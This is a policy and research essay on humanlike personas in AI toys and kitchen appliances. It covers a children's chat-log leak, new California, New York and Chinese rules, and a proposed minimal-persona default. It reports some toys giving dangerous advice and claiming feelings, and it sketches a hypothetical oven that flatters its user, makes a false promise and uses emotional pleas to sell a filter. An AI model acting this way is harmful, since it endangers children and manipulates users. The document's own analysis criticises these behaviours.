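Bondu sells a soft toy that chats with children and teaches them. In January 2026 two security researchers found that they could read about 50,000 conversations between children and their toys just by logging in to the company's web console with an ordinary Google account, according to Malwarebytes' *An AI plush toy exposed thousands of private chats with children* (2026). HotHardware's *AI Toy Privacy Fumble Exposes 50,000 Private Chat Logs With Kids* adds that the console also showed names, birth dates, family details and children's preferences. Bondu quickly closed the console after the researchers contacted it, and said it had found no sign that anyone else had misused the console.

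Poor security caused this, but the persona affected what strangers could have read. Children tell a toy they see as a friend about their families and fears, whereas a talking thermostat's records would mostly contain requests to change the temperature.

Protecting children from bad content can also put their privacy at risk. Curio lets parents read full transcripts of their child's conversations and keeps them for 90 days unless a parent deletes them sooner. Reading transcripts is probably the best way to find out whether a toy has been talking about knives, but the company has to store them first, and stored transcripts can leak. Keeping them for only a week would reduce that risk and still give most parents time to look.

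### Which harms come from the character?

Toys that did badly on content didn't always do badly on privacy. Kumma was the worst of the 2025 toys at refusing dangerous questions, but it recorded only while somebody held a button in its paw. Grok refused nearly all of them, but it listened whenever it was on and several times joined conversations that nobody had meant it to hear. Sorting the cases by cause shows which ones a different persona could have prevented.

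| What happened | Main cause | Would a plainer character have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Kumma explained how to light a match | Weak content safeguards | A little, by making the steps less inviting |
| Kumma raised explicit subjects in long chats | Safeguards that weakened over time | Perhaps, if children talked to it for less time |
| A teddy bear answered a question about babies with a remark about killing | Speech recognition | No |
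| Grok joined in nearby conversations | A microphone that was always on | No |
| Strangers could read Bondu's transcripts | Poor security | Not with the leak, but children might have confided less |
| Gabbo answered sadness with cheerfulness | Mishearing and a relentlessly happy manner | Partly |
| Miko 3 said it would be "very sad" if the user went away | Claimed feelings | Yes |
| Children grieved for Moxie | Attachment and dependence on a server | Partly, though the robot would still have stopped working |

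Most of the incidents that made headlines were content or security failures that better engineering could fix. Harms from the character itself are harder to notice, and the evidence for them is much weaker. Nobody has yet followed children who grew up with a talking toy, and no experiment has compared children given a toy that calls itself their best friend with children given the same toy without that claim.

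The lack of evidence matters more for children than for adults. If ElliQ does nothing for loneliness, New York will have wasted some money, though most users will have enjoyed the jokes. But if talking toys affect how children learn to make friends, parents may not find out until the children are older and it is too late to repeat their early years.

This is a reason to be careful about particular claims a toy makes, but not to remove its character, since children would supply one anyway. All four of PIRG's toys introduced themselves as a friend or buddy, and Miko 3 came with a card addressed to "best buddy". The Cambridge researchers recommend limiting how far toys encourage children to befriend them or confide in them. A toy bear designed that way could still have a name, a silly voice and a love of honey. If a child told it she was sad, it could suggest that she tell her dad.

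## Where the law draws the line

Governments have begun to regulate the features that make up a persona, mostly to protect children. Rules in California, New York and China concern devices that claim to have feelings, remember a relationship with the user or appeal to the user's emotions. All three places allow a refrigerator to answer questions and to have a human name and a pleasant voice. California and New York have also banned the sale of toys that act as companions. Depending on how courts read the bans, they could cover even a toy bear that tells a sad child to go to her dad.

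### California's exemption for smart speakers

California's governor signed SB 243, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), that October. It covers "companion chatbots", which it defines as AI systems that converse in ordinary language, respond in an adaptive, humanlike way and can meet a user's social needs, including by having humanlike features and being able to keep up a relationship over several conversations.

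The law exempts a stand-alone device that works as a speaker and voice-activated assistant, provided it doesn't sustain a relationship across conversations or say things "likely to elicit emotional responses in the user". A smart speaker can therefore have a light persona, including a human name, but it would lose the exemption if it acted as a user's friend.

A device that doesn't qualify for the exemption is a companion chatbot only if it is also capable of meeting social needs. But a maker can't avoid that classification just by calling its product an assistant. *SB 867* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a later bill, points out that general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Gemini can also be companion chatbots, because many of them speak in the first person, use emotional language and recall earlier chats. Gemini is one of the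 assistants on Samsung's Family Hub refrigerator.

California allows a companion chatbot to have a full persona, as long as its operator takes certain precautions. The operator must tell users that the chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must publish a procedure for handling talk of suicide. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000.

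In September 2026, California added time limits for minors and a duty to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). If Penny counted as a companion chatbot, her maker would need a plan for conversations about suicide, but she could still say she was worried about the chicken.

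### New York's list of barred features

New York chose to restrict the personas that chatbots can present to minors. Governor Kathy Hochul signed S9051B, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), on October 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. She said that no company should offer children chatbots that encourage self-harm or pose as "their friend or more", according to *As New York’s mom Governor, I’m taking action* (Gioino, 2026).

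The law covers any generative AI that converses in writing or speech and gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". That includes a conversational refrigerator as well as ChatGPT. It lists twelve features that companies may not offer to minors, and seven of them describe parts of a persona:

| What the law bars for minors | How a refrigerator might do it |
|---|---|
| Suggesting that it is human or alive, or has human emotions | "I'd feel awful if you got ill." |
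| Implying a personal or professional relationship, or a position of authority | "Speaking as your nutritionist..." |
| Personal opinions and emotional appeals | "Strawberry is my favorite." |
| Flattery and sycophancy | "You're the best cook in this house." |
| Unprompted questions or remarks about the user's emotions | "You seem a bit down today." |
| Using health details or personal matters that the user mentioned more than 12 hours ago or in an earlier session | Bringing up the bad night after the prawns |
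| Deceiving minors about its mechanical, non-sentient nature | "It's lonely in here when you shut the door." |

The law also lets the attorney general ban other features that simulate companionship. Its remaining four prohibitions cover things like sexual content and encouragement of self-harm, which would be just as dangerous from a device with no persona.

The law's prohibitions fit the evidence on trust fairly well. A medical title raised older people's trust in a smart speaker without improving its advice, and the law bars that sort of claim. It also bars flattery, which was associated with successful persuasion in another experiment. However, this evidence comes from adults, whom the law mostly does not protect.

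The rule on memory is meant to stop a machine from pretending to know a child, but it could make the machine's advice more dangerous. Suppose a ten-year-old tells the refrigerator on Monday that nuts make her ill, and on Tuesday she asks it for a snack. Her allergy is health information that she provided more than 12 hours earlier, so on a literal reading the refrigerator can't use it. It probably could if her father had entered the allergy, because the rule covers only information from the user.

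Companies may offer the barred features to adults only after using an approved method to determine that they aren't minors. Companies can take a user's word about their age only if the user says they are a minor. The law firm Fox Rothschild thinks that this effectively requires companies to check ages, and that the law goes "significantly further" than earlier ones on AI companions.

Age checks work better on a phone than on a shared kitchen appliance. A woman can prove her age when she sets up the refrigerator, but the next person to speak to it may be her son, and the law has no separate rule for shared devices. The maker could try to recognize each voice, but it would be simpler to remove the barred features for everyone in New York, especially with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. Adults who like Penny could then lose most of her character because of a rule written for children.

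### What became of the ban on "I"

The bill's first version, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), would also have barred a chatbot from calling itself "I", "my" or "me" when talking to a minor. Under that version, the "I" in Bixby's reply "I'm turning on the Sphere Ice mode" would have been an unsafe feature if the user was a minor.

The Business Council, a New York business group, objected in its memo *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that a shopping assistant would break this rule by saying "I found three options for you". The group argued that language models communicate in the first person and that doing so isn't harmful in itself. The memo dates from May 9, 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*.

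The second version of the bill, the New York State Senate's amended *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), no longer includes the pronoun ban, and neither does the enacted law. The bill's text gives no reason for the change, so it is unclear whether the Business Council's objection caused it.

Dropping the ban probably did children little harm. In the experiments described earlier, changing "the system" to "I" didn't make a system seem more human overall, and it had mixed effects on how accurate the system's answers seemed. But a rule about pronouns would have been easy to enforce, because anyone can hear whether a device says "I". Deciding whether a reply is a personal opinion is much harder. "I'd throw that chicken away" sounds more like an opinion than "That chicken should go", but both give the same advice.

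Lawmakers made another change that matters more for personas. The first version barred a chatbot from suggesting it was any "real or fictional individual or character", which might have ruled out all personas for minors. The enacted law bars only characters that are human or alive, or that have human emotions. A refrigerator may therefore introduce itself to a child as Penny, as long as it is openly a machine.

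The rule on flattery originally applied only when a chatbot put flattery ahead of the user's safety, but the enacted law bars all flattery of minors. The Business Council had complained that an AI tutor would break the rule on opinions by saying "I think you did a great job on that answer". That reply is still legally risky, and may now count as flattery too.

The first version also let injured people sue for damages, including punitive damages. The Business Council wanted only the attorney general to enforce the law, and the enacted version made that change. The council also objected to the limits on opinions and memory and to the attorney general's power to add to the list, but both stayed in the law.

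### Rules that protect adults

Suppose Penny tells a 40-year-old mother that she worries about the children drinking that water, and offers to order a new filter. The New York law doesn't prohibit this if the maker has checked the mother's age, and neither does SB 243. Ordinary consumer law forbids lying about the filter, but Penny can make this plea without saying anything false about the water. China and the European Union have rules on manipulation that cover adults.

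China's measures have been in force since July 15, 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a law firm's summary, they apply to services that imitate a person's personality, thinking and way of communicating to provide "ongoing emotional interaction". They exclude services that don't involve it, such as customer service, question answering, work assistants and education.

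Companies that provide emotional interaction may not emotionally manipulate users into unreasonable decisions against their own interests, encourage emotional dependence, or design a service to replace real social contact. They must remind users who seem overly dependent that they are talking to AI, and give older users guidance and safety warnings. Penny's plea might break the rule on manipulation, but only if Penny's maker provides ongoing emotional interaction. The maker could argue that Penny is mainly meant to answer questions about food.

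Under one Chinese rule, when a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and not keep them there by continuing the conversation. That appears to rule out "I want to say one more thing", the reply that kept people longest in the experiment with Jessie. New York's list is weaker here. It would bar Jessie from telling a minor "I exist solely for you", which is an emotional appeal, but it might well allow "one more thing" because that makes no claim about feelings.

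The fines are small for a large manufacturer. They reach 100,000 yuan (about $15,000) in serious cases, and 200,000 yuan if a violation endangers people's lives and health and causes harm. Authorities can also order a company to stop providing the service.

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, bans AI that uses purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. Both bans have applied since February 2025, but only to AI that materially distorts people's behavior in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. An appliance that persuades its owner to buy an unnecessary $50 water filter probably doesn't meet that test, but a companion that talked a lonely man out of his savings might.

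The Act also requires companies to make sure people know when they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. It set August 2026 as the starting date. Most adults can see that a talking refrigerator is a machine, so this duty will rarely affect kitchen appliances.

### A refrigerator, a speaker and a teddy bear

These laws would probably have little effect on a refrigerator that answers questions about food in a flat voice. In California it is unlikely to count as a companion chatbot, because it isn't built to meet anyone's social needs. China's measures exclude question answering.

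New York's law covers the refrigerator unless an exemption applies. One exemption is for systems that companies provide solely for efficiency improvements, research or technical assistance, as long as they can't respond on other subjects. The refrigerator might qualify if it declines to discuss unrelated subjects such as football. Without the exemption, its maker would mainly have to resolve the problem with allergies, because the refrigerator makes no claims about feelings or friendship. If the maker gave it Penny's character, the maker would have to remove most of that character for minors, leaving little more than the name, the voice and the word "I".

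**A speaker that remembers and jokes** is the hardest case. To stay exempt in California, it must not sustain a relationship with the user or say things likely to elicit an emotional response. A joke is meant to elicit at least a slight one, and the statute doesn't specify how strong the response has to be. It also doesn't define a relationship. Remembering that somebody likes pepperoni probably isn't one, but asking how yesterday's job interview went could be the start of one. If the speaker lost its exemption and counted as a companion chatbot, its maker would have the same duties as the maker of a companion app.

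In New York the speaker could still joke with children, but it couldn't suggest that it has human emotions, as Alexa does when it says it is "a bit sentimental" over R2D2 and the Sweet style does when it claims to be "radiating pure joy!" The Brief style's "All systems operational" seems to be allowed. The speaker also couldn't ask a child about something personal from the day before. China's measures probably don't apply unless the speaker provides ongoing emotional interaction in addition to carrying out tasks.

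A teddy bear that chats is the product most likely to be illegal. California's SB 867, which the governor signed on September 10, 2026, bans the manufacture and sale of toys that include a companion chatbot until January 1, 2031. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026), defines a toy as a physical product designed, marketed or manufactured for play by children under 16. The first draft, the California Legislature's *Companion Chat Bots in Toys* (2025), set the age limit at 12, and lawmakers later raised it to under 18 before settling on under 16.

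Hochul signed a similar ban on November 24, 2026. It covers toys for children aged 12 and under, whether sold online or in shops (Hughes, 2026, *Sale of AI-enabled children's toys to be banned in NY*). Under the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Chatbot Toys* (2026), the ban starts 90 days after signing and lasts five years, so it will run from late February 2027 to late February 2032. It starts too late for the 2026 holiday shopping season, and Hochul could only warn parents to choose carefully. Penalties reach $15,000 a day for each violation, and the state doesn't have to prove that a toy hurt anyone.

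A talking toy bear for 14-year-olds could therefore be legal in New York and illegal in California, although the New York version would still have to leave out the barred features.

Neither state bans every toy that uses a language model. New York's ban covers toys containing an "AI companion", a term it takes from a 2025 law about AI that simulates human relationships. The Business Council says that definition covers only systems that keep data from earlier conversations, ask unsolicited emotional questions and carry on a personal dialogue. If courts agree, a toy that carries nothing over from one conversation to the next might be legal. California's definition also mentions the ability to sustain a relationship over time. Makers may respond by selling toys that carry over as little from past conversations as Miko 3 does.

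China would allow the bear under certain conditions. Children under 14 need a guardian's consent, and minors must use a restricted mode with time limits. The bear couldn't pose as a member of the child's family.

| Product | California | New York | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refrigerator that answers questions | Probably not a companion chatbot | Allowed, but health details from children are a problem | Outside the measures | Allowed |
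| Speaker that remembers and jokes | Allowed, with extra duties if it counts as a companion | Allowed, without claimed feelings or old personal details for minors | Probably outside the measures | Allowed |
| Teddy bear that chats | No sales until 2031 if it counts as a companion | No sales from February 2027 to February 2032 if it counts as a companion | Allowed with consent and a restricted mode | Allowed, if children learn that it is AI and it doesn't exploit their age to cause significant harm |

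### The argument over banning toys

The California ban passed easily. The state Senate approved it 39–0 in its first vote, and the Assembly approved it 74–1. Its supporters included the state's branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics. Opposition came mostly from outside the legislature, including from the California Retailers Association.

Sameer Hinduja, who studies how young people use technology, argues in *Banning AI Toys for Four Years Won't Make Kids Safer* (2026) that public testing already works. He points out that FoloToy fixed its Kumma bear within weeks of the PIRG report, without a ban. But the Alilo bunny failed two years running. Bad publicity seems to work on only some companies, which is an argument for enforceable rules of some kind. Hinduja wants those too, in the form of safety standards.

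His better argument is that a ban treats careful and careless companies alike. He imagines one toy whose maker gives parents transcripts, deletes them after 90 days and provides working parental controls, and another whose maker does none of this. California bans both. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026) makes the same objection, that companies have no reason to compete on safety if their product is illegal however safe it is. The foundation notes that California normally regulates toys by identifying specific hazards and setting standards for them.

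Hinduja also thinks the new danger of a talking teddy bear is what it says, which standards can govern. He doubts that attachment is the problem, because children have always loved teddy bears and told them secrets, and developmental researchers consider this healthy. His view seems right about what the bear says on knives and matches, but it is less convincing about friendship, because a company now decides whether the bear tells a child that it will miss her.

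But lawmakers can restrict such claims without banning the toy, and New York had just done so. Four weeks before she signed the toy ban, Hochul signed the law that stops any chatbot from telling a minor that it is a friend or has feelings. That law also bars the unprompted emotional questions that help define an AI companion. If the Business Council's reading of the definition is correct, a bear that obeyed the October law might not be an AI companion, in which case the November ban wouldn't cover it. The ban would then mostly catch toys that already broke the October law, but it would still help because the state could act against the sale of a toy without first showing what it had said to a particular child.

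Another objection is that children without talking toys may still use chatbots on phones and tablets. Hinduja and a colleague found that three in five American teenagers had used a conversational chatbot, and that nearly half of those had had at least one harmful experience with it. However, neither state has ignored this problem. California put time limits on minors' chatbot use on the same day it banned the toys, and New York's list of barred features applies on every screen.

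The sponsors reply that regulators need time. In his office's *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor’s Desk*, Steve Padilla, who wrote the California ban, says it "hits the pause button" so that the state can get the protections right. In New York, Andrew Gounardes argues that a pause lets experts study the toys before the toys do more damage. His office's *Sen. Gounardes’ Moratorium on AI Chatbot Toys Passes State Senate* (2026) cites a tester who told a Miko robot that she liked jumping off her bunk, and the robot suggested a tree, the roof and a window as well.

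This reply is reasonable for young children, but it assumes that somebody will use the time to study the risks. Hinduja predicts that the state will know about as little in 2031 as it does now, and the texts of both bans give him some support. Gounardes' office said a task force from several state agencies would study the risks during the ban. The bill's first version, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Chatbot Toys*, had a section headed "Interagency study", but the version that passed doesn't. California's ban doesn't require anyone to do a study or write standards either.

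Gounardes may want more than a temporary ban. City & State (2026) quotes him saying there is "no way in hell" that a teddy bear or Barbie should have a chatbot in it. New York's lawmakers can extend the ban when it expires, but without new evidence they would have to base that decision on much the same grounds as this year's.

Hinduja goes too far when he says a sales ban removes the conditions for gathering evidence. Families in most other states can still buy the toys, so researchers could follow children there for several years and compare them with children in California and New York. California's ban also seems to allow a study within the state, because it covers making and selling the toys but not owning them or giving them away. New York's ban also covers distributing them, which might stop a university from giving the toys to participating families.

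## What a minimal-persona default would require

Most of the new laws concern children and companion services, so makers can still give an adult's oven or refrigerator almost any character they like. Persona minimization is a proposal that these ordinary devices should have only the humanlike cues their function needs, and that anything more should require a justification or the user's choice. The word "needs" is the weak point, because a maker could argue that an oven needs humor to encourage people to cook. The proposal is useful only if someone independent of the maker can test a device against it.

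### A rule that a stranger could check

The version below is for low-stakes embedded devices.

| At first use | Cues | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| On | A clear voice, questions the task needs, warnings, "I" where the wording needs it | The device works worse without the first three, and the evidence against "I" is weak |
| Off, but the user may turn them on | A human first name, a face on the screen, greetings, jokes, small talk, stated tastes, the user's name | Many people enjoy them, and the evidence of harm is modest |
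| Off until the maker has evidence of benefit | Claimed feelings or concern, professional titles, flattery, unprompted questions about the user's life, stored records presented as a shared past | They give people false reasons to trust, confide or feel guilty |

Evidence of benefit means a published test of the same product with and without the cue. People using the version with the cue must do better at something they need to do, such as remembering to take their tablets, without accepting more wrong answers from the device.

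Companion robots for adults are exempt because they are made to provide company. A device is also exempt if someone sets it up for a person whose disability makes a particular cue useful. Talking toys, where they are legal, may have a name and a silly voice from the start, but any claim that a toy is a child's friend still needs evidence.

The device would have to drop any persona the user has chosen when it answers a question about health or food safety, or offers something for sale.

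To check an oven, a tester would take it out of the box, skip every optional setup step and make fifty requests. Thirty would be ordinary, ten would mention a bad mood, and ten would invite a personal reply, such as "Do you like me?" The oven would fail if any reply contained a cue that should be off. The tester would repeat the test after each major software update.

A device that listens for its own name needs one that people rarely say when they aren't addressing it, so "oven" is a poor choice in a kitchen. A brand name or a made-up word works as well as a human name like "Marco".

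The tester could take a more detailed list of cues from *Dehumanizing Machines* (Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 350 Americans to mark what seemed humanlike in chatbot replies and rewrite it. They combined these edits with earlier proposals to list 28 kinds of change, such as removing sympathy, interest in the user's views, or any suggestion of a remembered past. A maker couldn't adopt the whole list, because some participants removed expressions of uncertainty and others added them. Researchers have also tested few of these changes. Of 11 earlier papers that proposed changes to a system's wording, only five checked whether the changes made the system seem less human.

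A maker who does nothing would probably not meet a minimal-persona default. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) scored 100 language models released from 2023 to 2025 on how much they tried to form a relationship with the user. The scores rose by almost a point a year on a ten-point scale. An oven maker who buys a ready-made model therefore gets some persona with it and has to remove it.

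### One oven, three ways

Suppose Dan puts a four-pound chicken in a talking oven and says, "Roast this chicken."

An oven called Marco tells Dan that roast chicken is its favorite and asks how heavy the bird is. Then it says, "Lovely! I've put us on 350 for an hour and a half, and I'll watch it like a hawk. You've had a rotten week, Dan, so go and sit down. Just get the thigh to 165 for me before you carve."

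A neutral oven asks, "What does the chicken weigh?" When Dan answers, it says, "350 degrees for an hour and a half. It's done when the thickest part of the thigh reaches 165."

The third oven gives only bare confirmations, so it can't act on "Roast this chicken." Dan has to look up the temperature and time and say, "Bake at 350 for 90 minutes." The oven replies, "350 degrees, 90 minutes."

| What Marco offers | Neutral oven | Bare oven | What Dan loses without it |
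|---|---|---|---|
| A name and a favorite dish | Removed | Removed | Some fun |
| Sympathy about his week | Removed | Removed | Perhaps some comfort, and a hint that the oven keeps records |
| A promise to watch the chicken | Removed | Removed | Nothing, since this oven has only a timer |
| A question about weight | Kept | Removed | Help with the cooking time |
| The 165-degree check | Kept | Removed | A safety warning |
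| Temperature and time | Kept | Kept | |

The rule requires the neutral oven, which lacks Marco's character but still converses, unlike the bare oven. A maker who took "less persona" to mean "fewer words" might delete the safety warning too. Some of Cheng and colleagues' participants would have agreed, since they cut unrequested information because overexplaining seemed human.

Marco's worst line is the promise to watch the chicken. The sympathy is presumptuous, but Dan might believe the promise and skip the thermometer.

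### Three rivals

An outright ban on personas in appliances would be simpler to announce, but someone would still have to define what it covered. Some of Cheng and colleagues' participants considered any reply to a person humanlike, so a strict ban could leave kitchen appliances with only buttons. A narrower ban would need a list of cues much like the one above. It would also stop a man who lives alone from having an oven that tells him jokes, even if he knows what it is and nobody else has to listen. Banning only claims to have feelings would be easier to defend, and the rule comes close to that in practice.

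Disclosure alone would let Marco keep his whole character, as long as he admitted to being a machine. Freire and colleagues summarize the philosopher Jonathan Birch's suggestions for making disclosure more effective. Developers could explain the system before people start using it, regularly prompt them to adjust the character's traits, or have the chatbot break character now and then. An oven that kept breaking character would soon become tiresome, but adjusting the traits fits the rule well, because a person who has just switched jokes on knows that the jokes are a setting.

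Disclosure can also go wrong when it is made in character. One of Cheng and colleagues' participants corrected a chatbot's claim to have been a teenager from 2008 to 2012 by changing "teenager" to "AI". The new sentence identifies the speaker as a machine but still implies that it had a youth.

The third alternative, matching the persona to the context, has the best evidence of the three. *Toward Metaphor-Fluid Conversation Design for Voice User Interfaces* had people rate 20 characters and 20 tasks on how formal and how dominant each should be, then paired each kind of task with the closest character. Commands got a genie, requests for information got the computer from *Star Trek*, small talk got an admirer, and errors got a search engine. Only the admirer is human, which is a problem for designers who assume that people want a device to resemble a person.

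The genie's average ratings for formality and dominance fell near the middle of both scales, close to what people wanted for commands. This match is less impressive than it looks because people disagreed widely about how formal and dominant a genie is, and averaging opposite opinions also gives a middling score. The next closest match for commands was the search engine.

Although people enjoyed the changing character more than Google Assistant's usual replies, they trusted the two almost equally (5.64 and 5.63 on a seven-point scale). Some found the changing character wordy, and its weather report was 42 words long, compared with 23 for Google Assistant's. The admirer also flattered a user who wanted a joke by saying they had the best taste in humor.

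Matching the persona to the context depends on the device recognizing that context, and a question about chicken can be a request for information, an expression of worry and an attempt at conversation at once. Matching could still be an option that users turn on. The rule already includes the best part of it, because it drops the character for health and sales.

Supporters of matching can make a stronger case against a plain default. *Behavior-Adaptive Conversational Agents* (2026) cites research in which a moderate amount of personality often worked best when people had a goal. If that holds for ovens, the neutral version may be slightly too plain for most people.

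### Does taking cues away work?

Many people name their robot vacuums, even though most of these machines have no face, express no opinions and produce little speech. A vacuum moves by itself and gets stuck under the sofa in ways its owner can't predict. According to the three-factor theory, that unpredictability alone gives people a reason to imagine what it wants. Díaz and colleagues point out that people even see happy or sad faces in car headlights.

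A minimal-persona default restricts only the character that the manufacturer supplies. Owners can still anthropomorphize their devices, which no rule can prevent. An owner who calls her vacuum Gerald has made up that character herself. Gerald never asks about her personal life or recommends a filter, and the manufacturer can't use an update to give him new opinions.

A more serious difficulty is that the neutral oven still talks. Freire and colleagues coined the term "linguistic pareidolia" for seeing a mind behind fluent language, much as people see faces in clouds. *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026) suggests that apparent intelligence may also lead people to see a system as personlike. If so, a good answer about chicken is a humanlike cue, and makers shouldn't remove it.

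*Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (2026) seems to support this pessimism. The researchers simulated conversations between users and an assistant because they couldn't randomly assign characteristics to real users. The assistant's style didn't affect how much of a mind the simulated users attributed to it, but giving it a memory did for two of the models that played the users. The results depended heavily on which model played the user, so they may reflect the models more than people.

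People responded to an AI's style in a four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues. The researchers used a steering vector, an adjustment to a language model's internal activity, to make the same model warmer and more sociable or colder and more formal. Each of 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday. On 100-point scales, people who had the sociable versions rated the AI about 14 points nearer to "friend" and further from "tool" than people who had the cold ones. They were also 11 points more inclined to think that AI seems conscious, and about six points sadder when conversations ended.

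All the versions were fluent, so a plainer manner can change what people think a device is even when it still converses well. Removing Marco would probably have a smaller effect, because the cold versions were colder than a neutral oven would be, and some participants spent the month discussing their feelings, which people rarely do with an oven.

Teenagers responded similarly in *I am here for you* (2025), which compared chatbots with "relational" and "transparent" styles. They felt closer to the relational chatbot (3.62 against 2.83) and trusted it more (3.95 against 3.64), but found the two about equally helpful.

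*AI and Consciousness* (2026) describes a small Korean study in which people judged samples of a chatbot's conversation. The chatbot seemed more conscious when it expressed emotion or reflected on its own thinking, and less so when it displayed knowledge. This is a reason to remove claims of feeling first. Factual answers can stay, since an oven can give the temperature of a cooked chicken thigh without seeming more alive.

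However, removing the feelings may not make people more careful. Freire and colleagues report a study by Colombatto, Birch and Fleming in which people who considered ChatGPT intelligent were more likely to accept its advice, while those who thought it had feelings were slightly less likely to. These are only correlations, but they suggest that Dan could stop seeing Marco as a friend and still accept all of the oven's advice about chicken. There is much better evidence that removing the feelings reduces attachment than that it reduces overreliance.

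Replacing a human character with a nonhuman one has had small effects. In the 2024 experiment by Desai and colleagues, people liked the doctor persona only slightly more than the health encyclopedia (4.32 against 4.22 on a five-point scale) and trusted the two about equally (5.66 and 5.63 on a seven-point scale). The differences may be small partly because the nonhuman characters still behaved much like the human ones. The "calculator", for example, discussed life insurance and asked about debts, much as a financial advisor would.

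All the characters had the same synthetic voice, yet some people heard more warmth in the human characters and described the encyclopedia as more robotic. A manufacturer may therefore be able to make a voice seem less human just by rewriting what it says.

Rules about wording would miss the effect of a device's shape. Schneiders, Papachristos and van Berkel (2021), in *The Effect of Embodied Anthropomorphism of Personal Assistants on User Perceptions*, 3D-printed three plastic home assistants. The plainest, which looked like a small speaker, was rated 1.4 on a nine-point scale of humanlikeness, and the most humanlike, which had eyes and little arms, was rated 7.7. Another 150 people each watched one of the three in videos of identical conversations. The shape changed how intelligent, likeable and practical the assistant seemed, but didn't significantly affect how good people thought it was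 overall. The rule therefore covers faces on screens. Owners can't turn off plastic arms, so a maker would have to sell them separately or leave them out.

### What people would lose

A minimal persona seems to reduce usefulness only slightly. Kirk and colleagues' participants rated the sociable and cold versions almost equally helpful throughout the month, with a difference of 0.2 points out of 100 (95% confidence interval -1.9 to 2.3). However, these ratings were opinions, and the study did not count completed tasks.

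In one experiment, training a model to sound less humanlike also didn't lower its overall benchmark score. In *HumT DumT*, Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025) measured how humanlike a text is by how much more likely it is to follow "he said" or "she said" than "it said". They then trained a small model on 500 pairs of answers in which people had preferred the less humanlike one. Its replies became less humanlike and its overall score on a standard benchmark rose, although it did worse on the part that tests casual chat. A model trained on people's preferences without regard to tone scored about as well, so the plainer style probably didn't cause the improvement.

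People would lose some enjoyment, at least at first. In the first conversation of Kirk and colleagues' trial, the sociable versions were 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to four points, because people had tired of the sociable versions and come to like the cold ones more. A company that tests Marco for an afternoon will overestimate how much customers will like him after a month.

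The moderately sociable versions were the most appealing and also produced the most attachment, so a maker can't easily remove the attachment without losing the appeal. Extreme coldness has a drawback too. Among people who chose to say goodbye to the AI at the end of the study, 15.8% of those with the coldest version felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions. A neutral oven should be brief and polite, but it doesn't need to be cold.

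People don't seem to miss the friendliness much when they choose between two answers. Annotators in the *HumT DumT* study preferred the plainer model's reply for 40% of prompts and the original model's for 36%, a difference that could be due to chance. Those who chose the plainer replies found them clearer and more honest about what an AI is, while others found the original replies friendly and engaging. Greetings may be an exception, since people tended to prefer the more humanlike ones.

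The effect of a plain default on learning time is less clear, because these experiments didn't time newcomers learning a device. Desai and colleagues cite a study by Jung and colleagues in which people found a chatbot modeled on a book less enjoyable but also less mentally demanding than one modeled on a human. The bare oven would clearly be slower to learn, because Dan would have to discover which commands it accepts.

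Older people may have more to lose, but they most need a device that recovers well from mistakes. *Toward Metaphor-Fluid Conversation Design for Voice User Interfaces* cites a 16-week study of 12 older adults in which a third of exchanges with a voice assistant went wrong. Participants in the paper's own survey wanted a device to be slightly formal after an error, and less domineering than at any other time. An oven with a neutral voice can do that by asking, "Was that fifteen minutes or fifty?"

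Older adults often describe voice assistants as companions, and Desai and colleagues mention design sessions in which older participants wanted a device that gives health information to be "compassionate". If a woman of 85 wants her device to ask how she slept, a minimal-persona default removes that question until somebody changes the setting, and she may not know that anybody can. The rule should therefore require that people be able to change the setting by voice, in ordinary words such as "be more chatty".

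For disabled people, the function of a cue matters more than how human it is. A blind cook needs the oven to speak its settings aloud, which the rule allows by default. Someone with memory problems might find a human name like "Marco" easier to remember than a brand name, or respond better to a reminder that begins with her name. The exemption lets her or a carer turn on those cues without also turning on jokes and expressions of sympathy.

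### Ten million ovens

People use low stakes to argue both for and against personas. Defenders say that an oven with a cheerful persona does little harm, so makers should be free to sell one. Critics reply that nobody needs one, and that small harms add up across millions of homes. The argument about small harms is incomplete, because small benefits add up too.

Critics will call the extra time a chatty appliance takes a waste, and defenders will call it entertainment. Adding up that time across many homes produces an impressive number but doesn't show who is right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 million homes have a talking oven and someone in each asks it for the weather once a day. If the forecast has 19 extra words and takes about eight seconds longer, as the genie's did, the extra time comes to roughly 22,000 hours a day.

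A charming persona can also make an appliance less safe. Suppose each of 10 million homes asks its oven one food-safety question a week, or 520 million a year in total, and the oven gets 10% of them wrong. If Marco, the oven's persona, is charming enough that people believe two more of every hundred wrong answers, they will believe 1.04 million more errors a year. If one in a thousand of those makes somebody ill, the persona will cause 1,040 illnesses a year.

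But suppose Marco also leads one home in a hundred to ask about the chicken instead of guessing, and that this prevents one illness a year for every hundred of those homes. That would prevent 1,000 illnesses a year. The two effects almost cancel out, and halving either guess would settle which is larger.

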